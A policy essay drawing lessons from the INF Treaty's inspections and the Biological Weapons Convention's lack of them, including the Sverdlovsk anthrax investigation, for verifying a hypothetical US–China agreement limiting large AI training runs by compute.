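# Lessons from the INF Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention for verifying limits on AI

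## What verification is and what an AI limit would have to check

Verification is how the parties to an agreement gather information about each other's conduct and judge whether it complies. Governments have relied on it mostly in arms control, where each side fears that the other will sign a limit and then arm in secret. Researchers now ask whether similar methods could support international limits on artificial intelligence, especially on training the most capable models. They can draw on two Cold War treaties with nearly opposite approaches to verification. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had unusually intrusive inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had none.

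Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, and could build no more. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft stayed legal. According to a Carnegie Endowment retrospective (2007), it was the first treaty in American history to put US inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors on American soil. Russia later took over the Soviet Union's place in the treaty. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of a breach.

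Governments began signing the BWC on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, nor the weapons to deliver them. Nearly 190 states belong to it, including the United States, Russia and China. It remains in force and still has no inspectors.

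### Seeing a breach, judging it and answering it

Verification consists of monitoring and judging compliance. Monitoring means gathering information through satellites, sensors, records or inspectors. A government or an international body then compares that information with the text of the agreement and decides whether a breach has occurred. Enforcement, which is what the other parties do about a breach, is not part of verification.

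The American case against Russia shows how separate these steps can be. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) records that the State Department found Russia in violation in four successive annual reports, from 2014 to 2017. To reach that finding, officials needed information about a particular cruise missile and had to conclude that it met the treaty's definition, which depended on its range and on its launch from the ground. In July 2014, the House Subcommittee on Strategic Forces held a hearing titled *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty: After Detection--What?* Repeating the finding in later reports did not lead to the missile's removal.

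Proving a breach to others can also be difficult, because the evidence that convinced one government's analysts may come from a source that the government must keep secret.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026, written with James McKeon) points out that nuclear verification takes two forms, which writers on AI often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks inside states that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. Under arms control treaties, states instead check one another's conduct against rules they have negotiated, and there is no general template for these checks.

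Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's core purpose as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Arms control also depends on finding a breach before it brings a decisive advantage. As a rule of thumb, detecting a breach and responding to it must together take less time than the cheat needs to benefit from it. Slow monitoring can therefore be enough when a violation takes a long time to bring an advantage, and a small violation may not matter at all.

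Paul Nitze, who had led the American INF delegation, defended the treaty on these grounds a week after its signing, in a speech preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile on its territory. But he argued that it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing, and that without those things the missiles would add little military capability. The standard was to detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond. Nitze's argument depends on a secret stock of missiles losing much of its value if nobody can practise with it, which may not be true of other technologies.

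How much doubt a government should accept is partly a political choice. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, states that "total certainty is unobtainable" and raises the question of what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives an example from the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. No technical expert had derived either number. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

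### Why states refuse access that would reassure their rivals

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states often refuse to give inspectors more access, even though it could reduce doubts about compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base, or what else the army keeps there. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to reassure the monitoring side without endangering the monitored side.

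Their model has two states. State B can secretly invest in arms in each period, at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, state A detects it with probability τ. A rewards B for complying and withdraws the reward when cheating comes to light. B can be kept honest only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side of the inequality represents B's temptation to cheat. G is what B gains by becoming newly armed, compared with being caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the value that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most A can offer as a reward. The bracket is the chance that B loses that reward, either because A detects the effort or because the new weapons become evident. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore B's expected loss from cheating, so the inequality sets a minimum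 level of monitoring, τ_min.

Safety sets a maximum. Suppose that openness improves A's prospects in a conflict, W_A(τ), because inspections reveal B's weaknesses. A may then prefer to exploit what it has learned, and B may prefer to shut the inspectors out and arm openly. Peace must be worth at least as much as these two alternatives together:

1 + δW_A(τ) − k + δ[λW_B + (1 − λ)V_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

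W_B is what conflict is worth to B once it is newly armed, V_B is what B receives if its open attempt to arm fails, and the 1 stands for the current period, which the parties have already settled. The right-hand side is everything the two sides can divide, now and in future. W_A rises with τ until the inequality fails at some level τ_max.

When τ_min is greater than τ_max, no level of inspection is workable, so the parties can make a deal only if A's own satellites and spies already reach τ_min. In Coe and Vaynman's analysis, the minimum rises when a state can arm quickly or when its arming would sharply shift the balance of power. Activities that are small, scattered or dual-use (having both permitted and prohibited uses) require more intrusive inspection to reach any given chance of detection. The maximum falls when the inspected sites also hold other secrets and when the state is generally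 closed.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the parties could add monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This result depends on the simplifying assumptions that monitoring costs nothing to run and never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain.

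The historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have detected the switch. Britain refused inspectors partly to hide how few war materials it had in stock. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed visits to presidential palaces and to the security office that both concealed the programmes and protected Saddam Hussein, whom Washington was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. In the INF talks, by contrast, negotiators found inspection procedures that both sides came to regard as safe enough.

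These cases are good evidence that governments reason this way, since much of the British record comes from cabinet papers, but weaker evidence of how often the trade-off is decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how many other failures had the same cause.

### What a training run is

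An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets these weights by repeatedly feeding the model text or other data, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights. Developers usually start with pretraining on large bodies of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. They measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, often called its compute.

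Runs of this size need specialised chips. These sit in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and the fast connections that let thousands of chips work on one model. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is a common yardstick. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and puts the power draw of a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts.

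Proposals for AI treaties tend to start from compute because of this physical bulk. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concentrates on training with very large numbers of specialised chips because verification looks comparatively tractable there. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Two of them are that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, and that an outside inspector would need access to the model, or trust in the developer, to know the loss.

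### An agreement between the United States and China

The following sections use an example from Daley. The United States and China each agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set number of operations on covered chips, the specialised processors named in the agreement. A run above this compute threshold is forbidden unless its operator declares it and submits to monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records, which a joint secretariat compares with chip inventories. The two countries agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be.

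The bargain provides warning but does not limit capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) goes further, with a draft treaty that bans training runs above one threshold and requires inspectors' approval for runs above a lower one. Daley stresses that a country has little reason even to announce its plans if it expects a short lead to give it a lasting monopoly.

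The choice of parties reflects where the hardware is. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Other countries that host chips would still have to cooperate. The two governments have so far agreed on much less than a limit on AI. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how this would work.

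Checking the example agreement would mean answering two questions: whether each declared run is what its operator claims, and whether anyone is conducting an undeclared one. Nuclear experience suggests that the second is harder. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest systems of nuclear verification, but an earlier IAEA system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. (A failure that nobody has discovered would not appear in such a count.)

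### How many chips, for how long

Four quantities determine the size of a run:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second when working with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak. If they achieve 40% of it, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, and a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days.

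The same formula shows what different thresholds would mean in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to prohibit runs above a fixed size, one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27.

| Operations in the run | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 | 289 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | about 4 years | 145 days |
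| 10^27 | about 8 years | 289 days |

The row for 5 × 10^26 corresponds to Grok 4, the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a fixed threshold soon covers many more runs than its drafters had in mind.

Efficiency gains have the opposite effect, since better methods get more capability from the same compute. The pseudonymous *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as stating in December 2026 that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably less. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement concerns most of the models Anthropic released that year, and that the strongest may well have used more. Even so, a threshold of 10^26 would miss many of the year's leading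 models. Lowering it to 10^25 would cover more of them, but would also cover a month's work by 10,000 chips.

Newer chips would shorten all the times in the table. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, is a little more than twice as fast with 16-bit numbers and would cut the 289 days to about 130. Chips also run faster with less precise numbers. Nesov puts the gain from 8-bit numbers at about 4.4 times on Nvidia's later Rubin chips, compared with the usual factor of two. The agreement would therefore have to specify how to count operations at each precision, or two engineers could report different totals for the same run.

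Developers can also do the same training with fewer chips by running them longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A developer that wants to finish sooner can add chips. It can also spread the work over several clusters, which is why Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn against simply exempting small clusters from monitoring. The supply of chips is growing too. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

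Timely detection depends as much on how long a run lasts as on its size. If a monitoring system needs 60 days to notice and confirm an undeclared run of 10^26 operations, it would catch a cheat using 10,000 of the example's H100-class chips more than seven months before the run ended. A cheat using 100,000 chips would already have had the finished model for a month by the time the system confirmed the run.

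## 1969–1992: A ban on biological weapons without inspections

The governments that wrote the BWC left out monitoring, so they never had to decide how quickly it should find a breach. British and American officials thought inspections of biological laboratories would be highly intrusive and could still miss a hidden programme. They also thought the weapons were hardly worth having.

### Why the drafts had no inspectors

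In 1969 the United States still had an offensive biological weapons programme, with stocks of lethal agents, incapacitating agents and crop diseases. Richard Nixon ordered a review soon after taking office. National Security Council staff summarised the case against the weapons for a meeting on 30 October. Commanders could not reliably predict the weapons' effects or confine them to a target. Infections take time to develop, so retaliating with biological weapons would take effect too late to help, and in an all-out war nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured keeping only defensive research.

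The staff admitted that intelligence on other countries' programmes was very limited and that almost any industrial nation could make the agents. They knew of no country that considered such weapons vital to its security, but with so little intelligence, this was weak evidence that no such country existed.

Nixon renounced all biological warfare on 25 November 1969. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), the order behind the announcement, confined American work to defence but still allowed research into the offensive aspects of an agent where defenders needed to know what they might face. An outsider would have trouble telling such research from the early stages of a weapons project.

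Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969. When a member of Parliament asked for international inspection of weapons sites, the minister George Thomson gave two reasons against it (Hansard, *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, 1969). He said that useful inspections of biological installations would be so intrusive that many states would find them "politically unacceptable", and that even these inspections could not guarantee that nobody was producing agents in secret.

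The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. The United States objected that many states kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would not surrender them without reliable assurance about everyone else's, according to the negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*. Biological weapons seemed an easier case. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies changed their position and submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* suggests that they were counting partly on the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using either kind of weapon in war.

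The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors in earlier arms control talks and was presumably among Thomson's "many states". But neither the British nor the Soviet draft would have required it to admit them. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, explained to the president in 1971 why the United States accepted this. Effective inspections would be extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", and the weapons were of doubtful use. All the agencies therefore considered a complaints procedure the only attainable system, and an adequate one for these particular weapons. The treaty would also bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted by itself.

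That reasoning holds only if other governments also see little use in the weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this means that G, the gain from becoming newly armed, is too small to justify the cost *k* of a secret programme. The right-hand side of their inequality is then negative, and a state complies even when nobody monitors it. If one government values the weapons more than its rivals suppose, the argument for doing without monitoring fails, and the rivals have no inspectors to alert them to the mistake.

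Some governments objected at the time. Sweden wanted the treaty to include a principle of verification. The UN General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none, but France abstained, partly because it found the controls inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham". SIPRI observed in its history of the negotiations that the great powers had easily set aside the problem of verifying compliance once they decided to give up these weapons. In its view, the deciding factor was how useful the military thought the weapons were.

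### What the treaty requires

Article I bans biological agents, toxins and the means of delivering them. Its wording is "never in any circumstances", so a member may not keep such weapons even to answer an attack in kind.

Article IV requires each member to take the measures needed, in line with its own constitutional procedures, to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. This obligation is useful against a private laboratory or a rogue official but does little when the government itself runs the programme.

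Article V requires members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems. They may do so through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations, but the article names no procedure, sets no deadline for a reply and creates no body to hear disputes. The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) describes the provision as vague and notes that later conferences of the members tried to clarify it. Half a century after the treaty opened for signature, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) still recommended that members develop procedures for consultations and complaints.

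Article VI lets a member that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". The article does not require the Council to investigate, but if it does, all members have agreed to cooperate, and the Council must tell them the results.

The treaty also did not provide for anyone to check that old stocks were gone. Members had nine months from its entry into force to destroy them or divert them to peaceful purposes. Canada had suggested that states with such weapons should at least notify the treaty's depositaries when they finished, but the final text does not require this. In the United States, the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to the president in January 1976 that they had complied.

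### How a veto stops a complaint

The Security Council has fifteen members. Five of them are permanent: the United States, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), China, Britain and France. Under the UN Charter, each can block any decision that is not merely procedural. A complaint about a secret weapons programme has to pass through these steps:

1. A government assembles its evidence. Without a right to inspect, it depends on its own intelligence, which it may be unwilling to reveal.
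2. The Council decides whether to put the complaint on its agenda. This is a procedural decision, which needs nine votes and which no member can veto.
3. A member proposes a resolution ordering an investigation. The Council treats this as a decision of substance, so nine votes are no longer enough. If one permanent member votes against, the resolution fails.
4. If an investigation does take place, the Council needs further votes to impose any penalty, and each permanent member can again use its veto.

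A precedent from 1952 shows that the Security Council could take up an accusation without being able to investigate it. Communist governments had accused the United States of waging germ warfare in Korea, and the United States itself asked the Council to have the charge investigated. The Council put the American proposal on its agenda on 25 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, but the Soviet Union vetoed it on 3 July.

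The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. This gives a complainant little protection, because the accused state can deny that the rule applies, and an ally with a permanent seat can veto the resolution. The rule also does not cover votes on enforcement.

Britain had tried to remove part of this obstacle. Its revised draft of August 1970, which SIPRI reprints, came with a proposed Council resolution that would have given the UN Secretary-General standing authority to investigate any complaint that biological weapons had been used. The Council would have voted on it once, before anyone knew which country would be accused.

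| Text | Complaint that a state used the weapons | Complaint of secret production |
|---|---|---|
| British draft, August 1970 | Secretary-General investigates without delay | Secretary-General investigates only if the Council asks |
| Soviet draft, March 1971 | Council decides whether to investigate | Council decides whether to investigate |
| Treaty, 1972 | Council decides whether to investigate | Council decides whether to investigate |

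The treaty's complaints article follows the Soviet draft almost word for word (Office of the Historian, *Draft Convention Submitted to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament*, 1971). In November 1971 a British minister acknowledged that the Secretary-General's role in complaints of use had been one of the main differences between the British and Soviet drafts (Hansard, 1971). He called the result the best available compromise and warned that reopening the wording could endanger it. Losing the Secretary-General's role mattered less for complaints of secret production, because the British draft would also have required a Security Council decision before anyone investigated them.

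### A ban defined by purpose

Under the BWC, whether a member may hold an agent depends on what the agent is for and how much of it there is. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, and a government may grow them to test protective masks. The same bacteria become illegal once their type or quantity has no such justification.

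The wording goes back to the British draft. The Soviet draft would have banned agents "not designed for" preventing disease or other peaceful purposes. The final text instead bans agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for such purposes, which at least lets outsiders compare the types and quantities with the stated purpose. For example, they could question a vaccine plant that grows far more bacteria than its vaccine output requires.

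The criterion names no organism or technique, so it still applies as science advances. Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". Biologists were only beginning to transfer genes between organisms when the treaty opened for signature, yet it needed no amendment to ban microbes altered for hostile purposes. Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that the same holds for gene editing and for pathogens designed with AI. A fixed list would have needed constant revision, and each revision would have shown weapons designers which agents remained legal.

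The drawback is that compliance depends on intent. An inspector can count fermenters, take samples and read production records, but the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Bombs filled with spores would prove hostile intent, but a government can avoid keeping them by holding a small culture and the equipment to multiply it when needed. The American programme had a practical reason to rely on fresh production, because biological agents decay and it had to replace part of its stocks every year.

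Bijl and colleagues propose to infer risk from signs that auditors can check, such as unexplained stocks of dangerous agents, weak oversight, poor safety records and hidden research plans. They would average each facility's scores and place it in one of four tiers. The worst tier would be grounds for an international review. This avoids having to prove a motive, but a careless civilian laboratory might score worse than a well-run weapons institute with convincing paperwork.

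### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million with a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with. News of the outbreak reached the West that autumn.

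American agencies concluded that the facility had accidentally released anthrax spores and that the victims had inhaled them. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Their explanation was plausible because anthrax had been present among livestock in the region since before 1917, and people can catch it by eating infected animals.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking to bring independent scientists to the city. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, attributing 79 to eating infected meat and 17 to skin contact. Meselson and three of his later co-authors attended the meetings. They could question the physicians but could not examine the site, and they found the account plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

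Another accusation had meanwhile damaged American credibility, giving skeptics a reason to doubt Washington's claims about Sverdlovsk. The Reagan administration had accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of using toxins known as "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists found that the samples consisted of bee droppings full of pollen.

Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the epidemic without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. The team obtained a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed the relatives and friends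 of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives, mainly to learn where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. The study covers 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

The team knew where 66 of these patients lived and worked. It mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and 57 of them fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it.

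Five patients who normally lived and worked elsewhere helped to establish the date. They had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base beside the facility, and gone home every evening. The classes began on Monday 2 April. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip from four in the morning until seven in the evening that day, and seldom blew from that direction again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April.

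Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther out, all in line with the strip and up to 50 kilometres from the compound. Contaminated meat could not easily explain a straight line of cases that matched the wind on a single day. Russian pathologists had also found signs that the victims had inhaled the spores.

The chairman of a Russian government committee on biological disarmament objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close to the site. The team answered with a standard model of how a cloud disperses, in which the dose along the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind. But the cloud also widens, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of four. Cases can therefore occur far downwind, as they did in this outbreak.

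The team also estimated how many spores had escaped. At a ceramics factory 2.8 kilometres from the source, about 2% of the workers in one building fell ill. If a dose of 8,000 spores would kill half the people exposed to it, and susceptibility varied as it did in a large experiment on monkeys, nine spores would kill 2%. According to the dispersal model, workers in the building would have inhaled that dose if the facility had released 4 billion spores. Other assumptions about infection gave a figure 150 times higher. By weight, the estimates ranged from a few milligrams to almost a gram.

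This evidence leaves little doubt about where the spores came from, but it does not by itself prove a breach of the BWC. Officials at the facility told Russian journalists that in 1979 they had been developing a better vaccine, which the treaty allows, and a gram of spores is not too much for a vaccine laboratory to hold. Meselson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet established what the compound was doing or why the spores escaped.

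### Two defectors and an admission

The compound belonged to a large secret weapons programme. Soon after signing the BWC, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medical products and developed biological weapons. It worked alongside military sites such as Compound 19. Its civilian work provided a peaceful explanation for the fermenters, cultures and staff. According to Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome Autopsy Specimens*, the Soviet Union secretly maintained and expanded its programme for decades.

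Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. He revealed that the Soviet programme was far larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed. In 1990, Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev's government in private rather than taking the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the time, they also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on ending the Cold War.

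The public admission came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, was by then Russian president. In April 1992 he ordered an end to offensive biological work. In May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the epidemic. He gave no details, and the chairman of his disarmament committee then cast doubt on the statement. That September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to biological sites.

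Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, left for the United States later in 1992 and became known there as Ken Alibek. He could describe how the whole organisation worked, including parts that Pasechnik had not seen. He also said that the Sverdlovsk release happened because workers had removed a clogged filter from a drying machine and the next shift had started it without a replacement. He had not been there, so his account is hearsay, but it fits a release from the compound on a single day.

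Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the treaty entered into force, and Yeltsin made his admission about seventeen years after. American agencies were right about Sverdlovsk within about a year of the outbreak, but it took fifteen years to get proof that independent scientists could examine. During that time, no government lodged a complaint under Article VI. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly confidence-building reports, but nobody checked them.

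### Treaty text, biology and politics

Other treaties of the period show that governments could have written a stronger text. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the IAEA, a Latin American treaty created its own agency, and the American-Soviet agreements on strategic weapons allowed monitoring by satellite and other remote means. The BWC could have included a right to visit suspicious sites, or an investigator who did not need the Council's permission. The British procedure for alleged use would not have been enough for Sverdlovsk, where the spores escaped from a country's own laboratory. A complaint about that would have concerned secret production, and every draft sent such complaints to the Council.

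Biological weapons work would have been hard to detect even under a better-drafted treaty. Satellites could photograph Compound 19 but could not show what was growing inside. Because anthrax occurs naturally, the government could credibly attribute the deaths to a natural outbreak, and it could credibly describe the laboratory's work as vaccine research. Thirteen years later, scientists could still find evidence of the outbreak in tissue samples, graves and the memories of relatives, but that evidence existed only because spores had escaped from the facility.

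The political causes lay on both sides. American and British officials had accepted a treaty without monitoring because they saw little use in the weapons, while the Soviet leadership evidently saw more. Soviet secrecy then kept investigators out for thirteen years, until the government changed. The treaty's provisions for investigation and the behaviour of anthrax were the same in 1992 as in 1979. The KGB had seized the hospital records in 1979, but in 1992 an adviser to the Russian president wrote letters of introduction for Meselson's team, and a member of parliament gave it the list of the dead. Even then, the team conducted no interviews inside Compound 19.

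## 1981–1987: Negotiating the INF Treaty's inspection rules

In 1987, while Meselson was still asking for permission to visit Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government agreed to let American officers inspect its missile bases. It had refused such inspections since the beginning of the nuclear age. The United States had demanded them for just as long, but gave up part of its demand once it had to consider having Soviet inspectors in its own plants.

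### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

*An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, apparently completed in November 1983, includes background on the long Soviet refusal to accept inspections. Baker, Hart and Doherty of the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation wrote it for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. They begin with the American plan of 1946 for an international agency to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan's inspections and its lack of a veto. In the test ban talks, Soviet diplomats objected that inspections gave foreigners a chance to spy and that each request for one amounted to an accusation of cheating.

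Some American demands for inspection may not have been meant to succeed. The Nixon administration made on-site inspection a condition for banning missiles with multiple warheads. According to Baker and colleagues, this relieved domestic pressure for a ban with little risk that Moscow would agree to one. The strategic arms agreements of the 1970s relied instead on national technical means, which are a state's own methods of watching another state remotely, such as satellites and signals interception. These worked well for missile silos, which are large and stay in one place.

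The missiles at issue in the INF talks were mobile. The Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads up to 5,000 kilometres, and its crews could hide it and move it quickly. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 and to negotiate in the meantime. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out two years later, as the American missiles were arriving, and formal talks resumed only in March 1985.

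The Soviet position on inspections then changed within about a year. In September 1986 the Soviet Union signed the Stockholm Document, an agreement among 35 states that let four-person teams inspect large military exercises. The host had no right to refuse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*. At the Reykjavik summit in October, Gorbachev's government accepted in principle intrusive inspections for the INF missiles. When George Shultz, the American secretary of state, raised verification in Moscow the following April, Gorbachev offered more than the United States was prepared to accept.

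Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, suggest why Gorbachev wanted a treaty quickly. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop making an INF agreement conditional on limits to strategic weapons and missile defence. Yakovlev's main argument was that Reagan was weakened by scandal and that only a major new initiative would produce an agreement before Reagan left office. The Politburo approved the change the next day. Gorbachev hoped to follow the INF Treaty with deep cuts in strategic weapons, and the Soviet military wanted to be rid of American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. These motives explain why the Soviet Union made concessions, but not why its leaders had stopped seeing inspectors as dangerous. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador, saw the new position as a symbol of growing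 trust between the two governments.

### Washington gives up access to any site

On 12 March 1987 American negotiators in Geneva proposed challenge inspections, which one party demands because it suspects a breach, possibly at an undeclared site. The inspections would take place at short notice, with no right of refusal. An official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* conceded that Soviet inspectors could in principle demand to visit the CIA's headquarters. The United States would then ask to see the KGB's, and the official expected that prospect to restrain both sides. The plan also included about 200 resident monitors on each side, at six to 14 facilities.

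The Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting the idea of inspections at any time and place, and Washington now had to plan for Soviet visits to defence contractors. One expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* thought the United States would lose more than it gained, because Soviet inspectors could learn about American production techniques. On 25 August, US negotiators presented a reduced plan. Officials said it would still prevent cheating without giving the Soviets an opening for espionage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Time called the turnaround extraordinary for Reagan, who had attacked an earlier treaty for its weak verification.

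So the United States, though the more open society, also faced Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. But the treaty had also become easier to verify. Under the draft of early March, each side could have kept 100 warheads on missiles outside Europe, and the other would have had to count them. In July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, so neither side would need to count them once they were all destroyed.

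Plant inspections remained in dispute until the last negotiating session, on 24 November. The Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987) reports that in the session's final minutes, Soviet officials accepted an American offer to open one ballistic missile plant and one plant for cruise missile launchers in return for access to comparable Soviet sites.

### A ban that a single missile could break

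The treaty, reproduced with its protocols in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, prohibited possessing, producing or flight-testing any ground-launched missile in the banned range. Shorter-range missiles had to be eliminated within 18 months and intermediate-range missiles within three years. After that, neither side could have any, so a single banned missile anywhere was proof of a breach.

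Even during the elimination period, a missile outside the declared sites was a violation unless it was in transit between them, and no journey could last more than 25 days.

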